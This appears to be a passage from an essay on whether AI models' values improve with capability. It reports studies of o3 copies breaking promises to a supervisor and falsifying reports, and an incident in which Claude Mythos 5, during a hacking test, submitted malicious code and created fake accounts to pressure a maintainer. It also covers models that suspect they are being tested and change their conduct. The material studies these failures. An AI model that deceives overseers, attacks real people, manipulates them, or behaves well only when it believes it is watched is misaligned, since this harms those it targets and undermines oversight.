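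In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) extended OpenAI and Apollo Research's experiment on reward-seeking to a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capability, before any safety training. One copy of each version was trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. A second copy of each was trained to believe the reverse.

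In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it could not complete the task without that tool. Early in training, the two copies, which held different beliefs about what the grader rewarded, were about equally honest. After more training, the model was more capable, but its honesty depended heavily on which belief it held. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports, showed the same pattern. This is evidence against the idea that capability brings good values however a model is trained, though the rewards probably caused the change in honesty rather than the capability.

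A more serious case occurred by accident in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. The institute had given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

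*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. A very capable model can therefore give the right answer and act against it, as Dung argued. To test the weak form, researchers would also need to know whether this gap between answers and actions shrinks as models with similar training become more capable.

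### Models that suspect a test

All of this evidence is harder to interpret if models know when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 10 to 15 percent of behavioral audits, up from 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. The tests differ, so these figures don't show a single trend.

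A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it normally would. Anthropic therefore used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases in which the suspicion affected a choice. According to figures quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it found such cases in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

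A model's awareness of being tested can change its behavior in either direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior, while adding it reduced such behavior. But Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, and believing it was in a test may have made its conduct worse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment anyway.

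More capable models are likely to be better at recognizing tests, so their behavior in tests could improve even if their values stayed the same. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected a test.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If every run counts, its true rate of misbehavior is probably below 0.3 percent, by the same 5 percent rule as for Rowen's countries. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and its true rate of misbehavior in that situation could be as high as about 7 percent.

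Researchers can partly get around this by changing what a model believes about its situation, as Højmark and colleagues did, or by studying its behavior in real use. Historical models may have an advantage here. If a model was trained only on text from before 1931, and its makers kept out later text and modern feedback, its training included nothing about AI safety tests, so it has little reason to suspect one.

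### What a fair forecast would specify

Rowen's forecasts were useful because they named an outcome, a date and an outside judge. They would have been more useful if he had also fixed the income threshold and the list of exceptions in advance. A fair forecast about AI values would need to settle several things before anyone sees the results:

- **The models.** The forecast should say which models count and how their developers trained them. If developers train for good behavior, a forecast about the chatbots they release is mostly a forecast about the developers' skill.
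- **Capability.** It needs a fixed measure and a fixed level. If no model reaches that level by the date, nobody has tested the forecast.
- **Values.** It needs a list of questions and situations, including some in which good conduct is costly, and an answer key that both sides accept. An outside body should keep the items secret, because training on a test can improve the score without improving conduct elsewhere.
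- **Exceptions.** It should say in advance whether misbehavior counts if a user provoked it, if someone had fine-tuned the model, or if the model thought the victims were simulated.
- **Date and probability.** It should give both, even if the forecaster expects moral insight to appear only at some higher level of capability.

The other side also needs to give its own forecast. Suppose a historical model and an equally capable modern twin answer 100 listed moral questions, and their disagreements are counted after correction for noise. Both sides then estimate the chance that, by the end of 2029, a pair as capable as the original ChatGPT will disagree on at most half as many questions as the smallest pair does. A believer in convergence might say 70 percent and a sceptic 15 percent. Someone who starts with a 20 percent belief in convergence would then move to about 54 percent if the prediction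 came true and about 8 percent if it failed.

Sceptics should also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. One such result would be that historical models reject more of their period's prejudices as they become more capable, even after researchers have removed dissenters' writing from the training data and kept out modern feedback. A sceptic who then called those models a special case would be doing what Rowen did with Russia.
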